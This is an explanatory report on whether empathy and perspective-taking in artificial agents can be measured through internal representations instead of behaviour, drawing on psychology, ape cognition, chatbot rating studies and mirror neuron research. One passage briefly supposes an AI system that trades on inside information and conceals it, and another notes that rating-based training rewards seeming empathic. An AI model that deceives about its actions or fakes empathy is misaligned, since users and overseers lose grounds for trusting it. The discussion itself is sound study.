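# Empathy and Perspective-Taking in Artificial Agents: Can They Be Measured by Representations Rather Than Behaviour?

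## What are empathy and perspective-taking, and what is a representation?

Empathy, broadly, is the capacity to understand or share what another is feeling. Perspective-taking is working out what another sees, knows, believes or feels from the other's position. Psychologists and philosophers study both mainly in people. But programs now hold conversations, play games with one another and steer robots, so researchers have begun to ask whether an artificial agent could have either capacity, and how to tell. The usual evidence is what the agent says and does. Some researchers would prefer to examine its internal representations, and count it as empathic if it represents another's state in the same way as its own.

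The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"), a term from the theory of art. Until then, people had mostly spoken of "sympathy", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy*. James Ward offered the same translation, according to Lanzoni.

### The fallen shelf

Suppose two agents, A and B, are working in a storeroom when a shelf falls and pins B's leg. A sees this happen and hears B cry out. A can lift the shelf, which will take time and may hurt, or walk on. A and B may be people or robots. If they are robots, B's distress is whatever internal state B enters when it is stuck and losing power. Whether such a state must involve feeling is a separate question.

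A can now respond in several ways. In *emotional contagion*, the noise agitates A, and A ends up in a state like B's without knowing that it began with B. Panic spreads through crowds this way. In *affective empathy*, A is in a state like B's because B is in it, and A knows that the distress is B's. In *cognitive empathy*, A knows that B is in pain and afraid without feeling anything in particular. In *empathic concern*, which many writers call sympathy or compassion, A wants B out from under the shelf for B's own sake. *Perspective-taking* is something A does rather than a state A is in. A works out what B can see from the floor, whether B believes that help is near, and how all this feels to B.

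Contagion can occur without cognitive empathy, affective empathy or perspective-taking. Cognitive empathy can occur without affective empathy. For example, a person who has never had vertigo can tell from a walker's behaviour at a cliff edge that the walker has it. Cognitive empathy can also occur without perspective-taking, since A may learn that the leg is broken just by hearing B shout it. Affective empathy always involves a little cognitive empathy, because A has to know whose distress it is. Without that knowledge, A's response is only contagion.

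Empathic concern requires a belief about how B is doing, but the belief may be wrong, and A need not share B's state. Batson (2011), in *These Things Called Empathy*, notes that we can feel sorry for a friend who has just learned she is losing her job without feeling hurt and afraid ourselves. Sharing her fear may even interfere with our concern for her. An airline passenger who becomes nervous because others are nervous on a rough flight, and then focuses on his own nerves, is likely to feel less for them. Psychologists call the self-directed version of this *personal distress*. B's cries make A feel bad, and A may relieve that feeling by leaving the storeroom. Batson cites a study in which parents at high risk of abusing a child more often reported distress at an infant's crying, while low-risk parents reported more sympathy and compassion.

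Helping doesn't settle which state A was in either, since A might lift the shelf in the storeroom to get at the goods underneath. De Vignemont and Singer (2006), in *The empathic brain*, imagine someone who helps a political prisoner escape out of hatred for the regime, without any empathy for the prisoner. They argue that helping doesn't require empathy, and that empathy alone isn't enough to make someone help because it must first turn into sympathy.

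### Conditions for empathy

De Vignemont and Singer wanted a definition narrow enough for brain research. On their account A empathises with B if:

1. A is in an affective state (an emotion, say, or pain);
2. A's state is isomorphic to B's, meaning that it has the same character;
3. observing or imagining B's state produced A's state;
4. A knows that B is the source of A's state.

Merely knowing that B is anxious fails condition 1. Sympathy fails condition 2, because one can be sorry that a friend is jealous without being jealous. Contagion fails condition 4. Condition 3 rules out coincidence. If the crash frightened both A and B, A's fear is not a response to B's.

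Condition 2 is vaguer than the others. De Vignemont and Singer leave open whether the two states need only share a valence (both unpleasant, for instance) or must also match in intensity and components. Batson criticises definitions of this type in general for not specifying how similar the states must be. Anyone who uses the definition to measure similarity between two internal states will therefore have to choose their own threshold.

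De Vignemont and Jacob (2012), in *What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?*, identified a problem with a version of the fourth condition that required only awareness of the other's state. Suppose A catches B's anxiety without knowing why, and a third person then mentions that B is anxious. A now has a state like B's, B's state caused it, and A knows about B's state. But A does not empathise, because A learned of B's anxiety from the third person rather than through sharing it. They therefore require that being in the shared state itself makes A aware that B's state caused it. This condition is demanding for a machine, because a shared state in one part of the system and a correct record of whom it belongs to in another would not meet it unless the two were connected.

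They also add a fifth condition, that A must care about B's affective life. In their running example, an infant screams while being vaccinated. His six-year-old sister tenses up as though the needle were entering her own shoulder (contagion). His mother is pained by his pain (empathy). The nurse feels sorry for him and keeps working (sympathy). The table sets out their scheme, using "cognitive empathy" for what they call standard mind reading, "empathic concern" for sympathy and "affective empathy" for empathy. "Yes" marks a condition that belongs to the response.

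| Condition | Cognitive empathy | Emotional contagion | Empathic concern | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is in an affective state | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A's state resembles B's | no | yes | no | yes |
| B's state caused A's | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A is aware of B's state | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sharing the state makes A aware of its cause | no | no | no | yes |
| A cares about B's affective life | no | no | yes | yes |

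The caring condition is the doubtful one, so this report leaves it out of its definition of "affective empathy". De Vignemont and Jacob support the condition with evidence that people respond less to the pain of someone who has treated them unfairly. But that evidence is about when empathy occurs, and something that helps cause empathy need not be part of what empathy is. Including caring in the definition would also partly settle, before any experiment, whether affective empathy leads to concern.

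### Eight things with one name

Other writers draw the boundaries elsewhere. Batson counts eight psychological states that researchers have called "empathy", all of which one might go through at lunch with the friend who is losing her job:

1. knowing what she thinks and feels;
2. taking on her posture or expression, or matching her neural activity;
3. coming to feel as she feels;
4. projecting oneself into her situation, as a novelist does with a character or a painter with a dead tree;
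5. imagining how she is thinking and feeling;
6. imagining how one would think and feel in her place;
7. feeling distress at the sight of her suffering;
8. feeling for her.

State 1 is cognitive empathy, 5 and 6 are forms of perspective-taking, 7 is personal distress and 8 is empathic concern. State 3 combines contagion and affective empathy, and psychologists have used both names for it. Batson says the term has so many meanings because researchers have used empathy to answer two unrelated questions: how one person can know what another thinks and feels, and what leads one person to respond with care to another's suffering. States 2 to 6 are possible answers to the first question. States 7 and 8 are reactions to knowing what another person thinks and feels.

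The list could be longer. Zaki (2016) makes the motive to help a third component of empathy, alongside sharing and understanding. The psychologist Ezra Stotland's 1969 definition included any emotional reaction to perceiving another's emotion, which, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, would make *Schadenfreude* a form of empathy. A wide conception has some merit, and *Empathy is not so perfect!* defends one that includes several linked processes. In people, imagining another's grief often leads to feeling some of it, and feeling it often leads to concern. But we have no reason to assume that these links hold in a machine, where an engineer can build one component without the others. Batson found no historical or logical reason to prefer one set of labels, and advised researchers to choose a set and keep to it.

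### Whose view, and who is in it

Developmental psychologists divide visual perspective-taking into two levels. At level 1, a person works out whether someone else can see an object, and at level 2, how the object looks to them. O'Connor, Plant and Riggs (2022), in *Autistic Adults Show Similar Performance and Sensitivity to Social Cues*, illustrate level 2 with a numeral on a table that looks like a 6 from one side and a 9 from the other. They say level 1 begins at 18 to 24 months and level 2 at four to five years.

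*What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic tests, which come from the psychologist John Flavell. Three-year-olds sat opposite an experimenter with a two-sided card between them, a dog on one side and a cat on the other, and correctly said which animal the experimenter could see. They were much less accurate when asked whether the experimenter saw a picture of a turtle upright or upside down.

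*Spontaneous Perspective Taking in Humans?* raises the possibility that only level 2 counts as perspective-taking, because taking a perspective means representing how something looks. In a level 1 task, A could work out whether B sees the crowbar by checking for obstacles along a straight line from B's eyes, without representing how anything looks to B. O'Connor and colleagues describe two ways to solve level 2 tasks: one can imagine moving one's own body to the other person's position, or leave it where it is and mentally rotate the objects. Rotating the objects also gives the right answer without any thought of the other person. For this reason, Ding and colleagues, who tested 163 four-year-olds on choosing the photograph that a photographer in another position would take, treat the scores as facts about performance and draw no conclusions about the processing behind them.

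With feelings, perspective-taking can mean imagining oneself in the other's place or imagining how the other feels there. A can ask, "What would I feel with my leg under there?" Or A can ask what B is feeling, given that B panics in tight spaces and A does not. Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997), in *Perspective Taking*, tested whether the two have different emotional effects. Undergraduates listened to a made-up radio interview with a young woman in serious need. A third were told to stay objective, a third to imagine how she felt, and a third to imagine how they themselves would feel in her situation. Imagining her feelings evoked empathic concern, which Batson and colleagues call empathy. Imagining their own feelings in her situation evoked both empathic concern and personal distress.

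The difference in distress is the useful result. The rise in concern is less certain because the comparison group was trying to stay detached, which may have lowered their concern even if imagination didn't raise it in the others. McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues ran a meta-analysis of experiments with these three kinds of instruction (*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*). In a later experiment, 303 students read posts about moderately bad experiences, and instructions to take the writer's perspective produced no more concern than no instructions.

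### How a network holds information

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, each holding a number. A unit takes the numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The *activity*, the list of numbers that the units hold at a given moment, changes from one input to the next. One can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A single layer of a large language model may have thousands of units.

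For a small example, let A be a robot whose network has a layer of only two units, and suppose that an experimenter records these activities:

| Situation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is stuck | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A is stuck | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B is stuck | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activity like this. The experimenter collects many episodes, labels each by whether any robot was stuck, and fits a weighted sum with a cut-off. Here "unit 1 plus unit 2, minus 4" works, because it equals −2 when neither robot is stuck and +2 when either one is. The probe's weights, (1, 1), also give a *direction*, a vector in the activity space along which the property varies. Activity moves along (1, 1) when either robot gets stuck, and a representation that responds the same way whichever agent has the role is *role-invariant*.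 Movement along (1, −1) goes from B being stuck to A being stuck, so it captures *role-binding*, the information about which agent a state belongs to. The same layer can hold both role-invariant and role-binding information.

A successful probe shows that the activity carries the information, but not that the robot uses it. For example, the temperature of A's motor carries information about how hard A has been working, even if no part of the control program ever reads it. A *representation*, as the term is used here, is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that the system uses as information about that thing. A probe can also detect the wrong property. If stuck robots always sounded an alarm in the training episodes, the probe may be detecting loudness rather than whether a robot is stuck.

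*Steering* tests whether a network uses a direction in its activity. The experimenter adds the direction while the network is running and watches what changes. Adding (2, 2) when nobody is stuck moves the activity from (1, 1) to (3, 3), which the probe classifies as trouble. If A now starts looking for a crowbar, the direction affects what A does. Adding (2, −2) when B is stuck turns (2, 4) into (4, 2), the pattern for A's own accident, and A might then stop lifting B's shelf and start pulling at its own leg. A careful experimenter also adds random vectors of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt the network and make the robot behave oddly.

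### From a concept to a measurement

To *operationalise* a concept is to decide which observation will count as measuring it. For empathy it could be a questionnaire score, a heart rate, the seconds before A lifts the shelf, or the output of a probe. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, operationalise empathic concern as a single number, λ, in artificial agents that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game each player earns more in any one round by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate. The agent scores each possible action by

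G_social = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

where G_self and G_other are the expected payoffs to itself and to its partner with the sign reversed, so that lower is better. At λ = 0 only its own payoff counts. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3, and defecting against a cooperator pays 5 to the defector and 0 to the victim. In a single round against a partner certain to cooperate, then, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 5(1 − λ), and cooperation wins once λ is above 0.4.

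Agents that learned to predict their partner did not cooperate when λ = 0, but they sustained cooperation when λ was large enough. Cognitive empathy without concern is therefore easy to build, at least in this restricted form. Albarracin and colleagues state that λ stands for empathic concern alone and that their agents have no affective sharing, although the paper's title might suggest otherwise.

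A measure has *construct validity* if it captures the concept it is named after. A measure can be precise and repeatable without having construct validity. Batson gives the example of a well-known 1976 experiment in which one- to two-day-old infants cried more at a recording of another infant's cry than at a synthetic cry or silence. The experimenters took this for an inborn, rudimentary form of empathic distress. Batson points out that the infants were an hour or so from their next feed, and that crying when another infant cries may be a way to compete for food or comfort. Nobody would call it empathy when one chick in a nest starts peeping and the rest join in. The experiment found a real difference in crying, but that difference may not be evidence of empathy.

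Researchers test construct validity by checking that a measure agrees with other measures of the same concept and diverges from measures of related concepts. A measure of affective empathy should stay low when A has only caught B's agitation, and also when A knows about B's distress but isn't distressed itself. The two-unit probe fails this test. It detects distress in either robot without error, but it would also give +2 for the activity (3, 3), which indicates trouble but not whose it is.

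## Why is behaviour not enough to show empathy?

A chatbot's kind message is ambiguous evidence of empathy, just as a newborn's crying turned out to be. Yet most of the evidence that artificial agents are empathic consists of such messages and people's ratings of them, and by that standard chatbots already do better than people.

### What the ratings measure

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 556 participants in all. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by GPT-4. They rated each reply on five-point scales for how well it reflected the account writer's emotional state, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was. Each reply's compassion score was the average of these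 three ratings, with the impersonal rating reversed.

The human competition was fairly strong. For experiments 1 and 2, students and research assistants picked the five best of ten online writers. For experiments 3 and 4, trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies.

| Experiment | Human writers | Raters | Mean score, AI | Mean score, humans | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
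| 1 | selected online writers | 54 | 4.08 | 3.50 | d = 0.73 |
| 2 | selected online writers | 197 | 4.06 | 3.60 | partial η² = 0.24 |
| 3 | crisis-line volunteers | 247 | 4.08 | 3.47 | partial η² = 0.39 |
| 4 | crisis-line volunteers | 58 | 3.91 | 3.41 | partial η² = 0.36 |

Here *d* is the difference in standard deviations, and partial η² is the share of the variation in scores associated with the author of the reply, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. In experiments 2 and 3, about half the raters knew which replies came from the AI. This knowledge cut the AI's lead from 0.65 to 0.27 points in experiment 2 and from 0.83 to 0.38 in experiment 3. The AI also led in experiment 4, where every reply carried a label.

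These raters were onlookers, judging replies to experiences that the researchers had written. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) studied recipients instead, in nine studies with 6,282 participants, according to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, describes one of the nine. The 725 participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and received a reply. Some believed that another participant had written it and others that an AI had, but in fact an AI wrote every reply. Those who believed in a human author found the reply more empathic, with d = 0.34. Zhao repeated the study as a class project with a different language model and 272 participants, and found d = 0.47. (Neither figure is directly comparable with the 0.73 in the table,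 because there each rater judged both kinds of reply.)

Rubin's team also had the AI write replies that stressed understanding, shared feeling or concern. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated the understanding replies almost the same whether they believed a human or an AI had written them, but rated the other two kinds lower when they believed an AI had. People seem more willing to believe that a machine knows how they feel than that it shares the feeling or cares.

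The compassion scores measure how compassionate a text seems to a reader, and the label effect measures how the reader's belief about the author changes those scores. Neither measures a state of the author. This is clearest in Rubin's study, where an AI wrote every reply, so differences between authors can't explain why one group gave higher ratings than the other.

For some purposes this is not a problem. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a recipient-focused view, on which whether the recipient feels comforted and cared for matters more than whether the empathy is "real". On that view, recipients' ratings are the right measure. But recipients seem to want more than a good reply. An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*, reports that when participants could choose the source of each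 reply, they chose a human in about 60% of trials, even though they rated the AI's replies higher. Some of Rubin's participants preferred to wait for a person who would only read their story and not reply.

High ratings also have explanations other than empathy. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) compares them to the "wisdom of the crowd", the tendency of the average of many guesses to be more accurate than most of the individual guesses. A model trained on the writing of many people may produce the reply that most readers would approve of, while any one human author has off days and odd habits. Length may also help. In a comparison of answers to 195 medical questions, health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations, but the chatbot's answers were much longer than the physicians'. Developers also commonly train chatbots on people's ratings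 of their replies, which favours replies that people rate highly, regardless of how the model produces them.

### Reading minds or reading cues

Even if ratings are unreliable, observing an agent's behaviour for long enough would expose some impostors. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and keeps quiet, which looks like deceit. But over many trials an observer would notice that it keeps quiet just as often when it has nothing to hide.

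It is much harder to expose a system that does the right thing every time for a different reason. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raised this problem about apes in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003). In an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter hid food in one of two cups. The subordinate, which got a head start, went for the food more often if the dominant had not watched the experimenter hide it. The subordinate may have worked out what the dominant had seen and therefore knew. But Povinelli and Vonk point out that a rule about visible behaviour would explain this equally well: stay away from food if a dominant was present and facing it when it went into the cup.

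In a further control, the experimenters replaced the dominant that had watched with another that had not. This doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because a subordinate would be bolder whether it took the newcomer to be ignorant or followed a rule about which animal had been facing the food.

The difficulty is general. Suppose a mind-reading animal observes cues c, uses them to attribute a mental state m = f(c) to another agent, and then takes an action a = g(m). Substituting for m gives a = g(f(c)), which is a rule that leads from cues to action. An animal that had only this combined rule would act like the mind-reader in every situation without representing m.

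The mind-reading explanation isn't simpler either. Povinelli and Vonk allow that chimpanzees form abstract concepts of behaviour, such as "threat display", and predict what usually follows, rather than learning thousands of separate reflexes. A chimpanzee that reads minds would need those same concepts to infer mental states from behaviour, so it would need everything a rule-following chimpanzee has, plus a system for making those inferences. In *We Don't Need a Microscope to Explore the Chimpanzee's Mind* (2004), they add that nobody knows the range of behaviour that each system could produce.

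The robots in the storeroom raise the same problem. Robot A lifts the shelf off robot B when it sees B pinned and hears B's alarm. A may represent B's distress, or it may follow a rule to lift whatever is on top of a sounding alarm. Observing more accidents like this won't show which, because A would lift the shelf in either case.

### Learning from one's own case

Povinelli and Vonk's solution, adapted from a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, is to make the right answer depend on something that only the animal's own experience could have taught it. A chimpanzee first plays with two buckets and learns that she can see with the blue one over her head but not with the red one. She is then shown, for the first time, two people wearing the buckets. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she is presumably treating that person as able to see. The colours must be arbitrary,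 and she must never have watched anyone else behave with a bucket on. In the notation above, the attributed state now depends on her own experience e as well as on the cues, so m = f(c, e). Two animals with the same c and different e should act differently, and no rule about c alone can produce that difference.

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) gave a version of this test to 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. An experimenter brought each ape a white cloth screen and moved food and other objects behind it. The cloth was opaque for 23 apes and, for the other 24, a mesh they could see through from close up. From a distance the two screens looked the same.

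The next day, after a short reminder, every ape watched the same video while an eye tracker recorded where it looked. In the video, an actor watches an ape-like character hide an object in one of two boxes, then goes behind the screen. The character moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The actor returns and reaches towards the space between the boxes for six seconds. Apes that had found the screen opaque should expect him to search the first box, because he could not have seen the character move the object, but apes that had seen through the screen should not expect this.

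Kano and colleagues scored each ape's looking as (x − y)/(x + y), where x is the time it spent looking at the first box and y the time at the other, so an ape with no preference scores 0. Scores were higher in the opaque group (p = 0.033, r = 0.39), and only that group favoured the first box more than chance would predict. However, 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box and so had no score, and the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. The result supports mind-reading, but it is one modest effect in 30 animals. In earlier versions of the test, chimpanzees used their own experience of a barrier when stealing food from a competitor, but not when begging or following someone's gaze.

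The apes may also have learned something less psychological, namely that this cloth blocks lines of sight, as a wall does, and then applied a rule they already had about how agents behave when something stands between them and an object. Kano and colleagues leave this possibility open. Povinelli, looking back on his book *Folk Physics for Apes* after twenty years, was less optimistic than before that experiments could reveal higher-order thinking in animals at all.

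*Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 92 pet dogs and two tunnels of different colours, one containing a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. In the first experiment, the experimenter sat down out of sight and made chopping noises, and 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel that would let them see her. They had learned what the screens did. But they were no more likely to follow her gaze to a bucket when she looked through the transparent screen than when she faced the opaque one. In the second experiment, the dogs did not prefer to steal the treat that the opaque screen hid from her. They may have lacked motivation, but the results suggest that an animal can know what a barrier does to its own view without applying this to anyone else's.

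This purely behavioural test bears on shared representations because an ape must use what it learned from its own experience to predict what the actor will do. The simplest mechanism would be a single, role-invariant representation of a blocked view, active both when the ape cannot see and when it takes someone else to be unable to see. The ape would also need role-binding, since it saw the object leave and the actor did not. But the ape would look in the same places if it had two separate codes and some way of translating between them, or if it had stored a fact about the cloth that wasn't tied to anyone's view.

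The animal's brain activity could separate them. In a method called *cross-decoding*, a researcher could train a probe on cases where an obstacle blocks the ape's own view, then test it on cases where an obstacle blocks the actor's view. The obstacles would have to differ, or the probe might succeed just by detecting a shared material, such as cloth.

A similar test would work for distress. Suppose robot A learns that yellow floor panels drain its battery, but has no information about how other robots behave on them. If A hurries over when robot B rolls onto a yellow panel, A has probably used its own history to work out B's state. That would be good evidence of cognitive empathy, though not of affective empathy. Experimenters can control an artificial agent's whole history, and researchers have already given reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error from rewards)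 tests modelled on those for apes. Language models are much less suitable, because their training text describes how people react to almost every kind of misfortune, so few cues would be new to them.

### The case for behaviour

Many philosophers would object that the argument so far treats behaviour as a mere symptom of something hidden. *Functionalists* hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what it leads to. Distress, for example, is roughly the state that damage tends to cause and that tends to lead to cries, withdrawal and efforts to make it stop. *Interpretationists* such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett tie the mind even more closely to behaviour. They hold that someone has a belief if attributing it is part of the best way to make sense of, or predict, what they do.

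Suppose A notices trouble in many forms, including new ones. It drops its own work when B's need is greater, stops when B turns out to be fine, and does this for years in situations that nobody designed as tests. An interpretationist would say that A knows when B is in trouble, and that no further fact about A's internals could confirm or refute this. We accept our friends' sympathy without examining their brains, so anyone who accepts that A behaves this way but won't say that it knows this should explain what is missing.

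Behaviour can also be evidence of inner structure. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) highlights the psychologist Andrew Whiten's criterion of an *intervening variable*. Suppose agent A responds to six signs of trouble in five ways. Thirty separate links from sign to response would produce this behaviour, but so would eleven links, with six running from the signs to one internal state and five from that state to the responses. Suppose A is then taught to give one of the five responses, fetching a crowbar, to a seventh sign, a flickering lamp. If A also gives the other four responses to the lamp without training, it probably has the single internal state.

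Povinelli and Vonk would accept the single state and ask what it represents. They think everyone agrees that chimpanzees have intervening variables, and that the dispute is over whether these represent mental states or only categories of behaviour. A functionalist can reply that if a variable responds to everything that indicates distress, and guides everything that an understanding of distress would guide, little is left to dispute. I think this reply is good for cognitive empathy but weaker for affective empathy, which requires a relation between A's response to B and A's response to its own damage. A may rarely do anything that reveals this relation.

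Better behavioural tests can also catch what weaker ones miss. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's o3 model try to persuade a target to choose one of three policies by revealing selected facts. In one experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only if the facts were relevant to its preferences. When o3 was shown the program's information and preferences, it did very well. When o3 had to find these out by asking, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well in both conditions. Yet o3 persuaded human targets better than people did, so a test with only human targets would have missed this weakness.

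The last argument for treating behaviour as evidence is that internal measures depend on it. Researchers train a probe for distress on cases they label according to the agent's situation or behaviour. To show that the agent uses the direction the probe has found, they steer the agent along that direction and watch what it does. Similarly, neuroscientists link a brain region to pain because it responds when people say that something hurts.

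A measure can become more reliable than the evidence that first supported it. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold. Later they used thermometers to correct those feelings, for instance when lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in snow. Researchers could likewise test a probe on clear cases and then use it to judge unclear ones. There are plenty of clear cases for a robot's blocked view, but there may be no case of affective empathy in a machine that everybody accepts.

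Functionalism does not make behaviour sufficient either. A causal role includes relations among internal states, and two systems can behave the same way while differing in those relations. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a table too large for anyone to build. The example shows that functionalists also have a reason to examine a system's internal states.

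### What "rather than behaviour" could mean

Measuring empathy by representations "rather than behaviour" could mean replacing behavioural evidence entirely, so that an internal pattern would decide the matter whatever the agent did. Complete replacement would remove the evidence that there is a representation to measure. A pattern counts as a representation only if the system uses it, and that use must make some difference to what the agent does or would do if it could. Replacement does have some appeal when an agent cannot act. If A is bolted to the floor, its failure to lift the shelf is no evidence against its empathy.

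Researchers could instead *supplement* behavioural evidence with internal evidence. Two chatbots might send equally compassionate replies even though only one keeps track of the user's distress across messages. Internal evidence is most useful when training has rewarded the appearance of empathy, because replies are then least informative. But researchers would have to decide in advance what to conclude if the two kinds of evidence conflict, for example if a probe detected shared distress in a consistently cruel agent.

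The most demanding option is to use representations to *explain* behaviour, here by proposing that a shared representation of distress causes A to help. If this is right, removing that representation should reduce A's helping without impairing its vision or its ability to lift, and altering the role-binding should send A to the wrong robot. The proposal should also predict what A will do in new kinds of accident. With suitable controls, such experiments would address Povinelli and Vonk's complaint about stories of deceitful chimpanzees, that nobody had specified what causal role the attributed mental state was supposed to play.

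## Do mirror neurons show that brains ignore who is acting?

The best-known candidates for role-invariant representations are *mirror neurons*, brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. A cell that responded identically in both cases would indicate what is being done but not who is doing it. The original recordings were of monkeys reaching for raisins, though many people have taken mirror neurons to be the basis of empathy. The cells' responses to acting and watching also match less closely than the name implies.

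### The Parma recordings

Giuseppe di Pellegrino and his colleagues at the University of Parma first described mirror neurons in *Understanding motor events* (1992). They recorded from area F5 of the macaque's premotor cortex, a region involved in planning movements. Cells there fire when the monkey grasps, holds or tears something. Many also fired when an experimenter picked up a piece of food or put it on a table.

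Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996) gave a fuller account in *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*. They recorded 532 F5 neurons in two macaques. For each neuron, they gave the monkey objects of different sizes to find out which of its own movements made the cell fire. A raisin, for example, requires a precision grip between thumb and index finger, while a large object requires the whole hand. An experimenter then grasped, placed and handled food in front of the monkey. As controls, the experimenter used pliers, mimed the actions without food, waved, and threatened the monkey.

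Ninety-two neurons, or 17% of those recorded, fired both when the monkey acted and when the experimenter did. They did not respond to the sight of food alone or a hand alone, and they responded little or not at all when the experimenter used pliers or mimed the action. Across 11 studies of F5, the share averages 33.6%, according to the review *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*. The share has tended to rise over time, probably because later researchers first selected neurons that were active during grasping.

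Gallese and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the monkey made small movements of its own while it watched, but its hand and mouth muscles showed no activity. The second was that the cells were purely visual and fired when the monkey grasped only because it saw its own hand. However, the 14 cells they tested in the dark all still fired when the monkey grasped.

The table shows how closely the actions that made each cell fire matched.

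| Match between own and observed action | Cells |
|---|---|
| Strict: same action, done in the same way | 29 |
| Broad: one grip when acting, several grips when watching | 7 |
| Broad: one action when acting, two or more when watching | 46 |
| Broad: grasping by hand when acting, by hand or mouth when watching | 3 |
| No clear match | 7 |

Of the 92 cells, 85 matched in some way, but half of all the cells were in a group with a loose criterion for matching. For example, a cell counted as a match if it fired when the monkey grasped and also when the monkey saw someone either grasp or place food.

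### Cells that depend on who is acting, and from where

Gallese and colleagues asked only whether a cell responded, not how strongly. Suppose a cell fires five times a second at rest, 40 times when the monkey grasps a raisin and 15 times when it watches someone else grasp one. This cell meets their definition of a mirror neuron, even though its firing rate differs greatly depending on who is acting.

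Many mirror neurons also respond to where the other agent is. Vittorio Caggiano and colleagues (2009) had an experimenter grasp objects either within the monkey's reach or beyond it. Of 105 mirror neurons, 28 responded more strongly to the near actions, 27 responded more strongly to the far ones and 50 showed no difference, according to *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*. A barrier changed some cells' responses to nearby actions, so those responses depended mainly on whether the monkey could get at the object. In a later study, Caggiano's team showed monkeys films of grasping from several angles. About three-quarters of the cells responded more strongly to particular viewpoints, and the rest responded much the same to all.

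Maranesi, Livi and Bonini (2017), in *Spatial and viewpoint selectivity for others' observed actions*, varied distance and viewpoint together, using live actions, and found that 60.8% of 148 mirror neurons were selective for location. A monkey always sees its own hand close up and from behind, so distance and viewpoint are good clues to whose hand it is, though these preferences aren't quite the same as a preference for self or other.

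Some cells even respond in opposite directions to acting and watching. Roy Mukamel and colleagues (2010) recorded from 1,177 cells in 21 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The patients grasped objects and made facial expressions, and watched others do the same. Some cells in the supplementary motor area and in and around the hippocampus responded to both acting and watching. A subset of these fired more when the patient acted and less when they watched. The doctors chose the electrode sites for medical reasons, so the study did not sample the human counterpart of F5.

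Similar cells exist in the macaque. Kraskov and colleagues (2009), in *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, tested 64 F5 neurons that send signals towards the spinal cord. Seventeen fired when the monkey grasped food and fell silent when it watched someone else grasp. Kraskov and colleagues suggest that this silence may help stop the monkey from making the movement it sees. *M1 Corticospinal Mirror Neurons and Their Role in Movement Suppression* covers 132 such cells in the primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly. It reports that watching changed the firing of 65 of them, increasing it in 38 and reducing it in 27.

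Cells of this kind are useful for keeping track of roles. Like the two-unit layer of robot A, a brain area can hold both role-invariant and role-binding information. A cell that fires more whenever anyone grasps indicates that there is a grasp, and a cell that raises its firing for the monkey's own grasp and lowers it for someone else's indicates whose grasp it is. The brain has other sources of this information, including the many premotor cells that fire only when the monkey acts and the sensations from the monkey's own moving hand.

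### Cross-decoding

A stricter test is whether the pattern that distinguishes one action from another is the same in acting and watching. Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023) tested this with cross-decoding in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails*. Two macaques learned to lift, twist or shift identical-looking objects, and a coloured light showed them which action to perform. The monkeys then watched a person perform the same actions. Of 240 F5 neurons, 177 were mirror neurons.

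Pomper and colleagues divided each action into 12 time steps and analysed each cell separately. In 458 of the 2,124 combinations of cell and time step, the cell's firing distinguished between the watched actions. A probe trained on the monkey's own actions could identify the watched ones in only 64 of these cases (14%). The 64 cases came from 32 cells, and only two of those cells used the same code for the monkey's own actions and the watched ones whenever they distinguished the watched ones.

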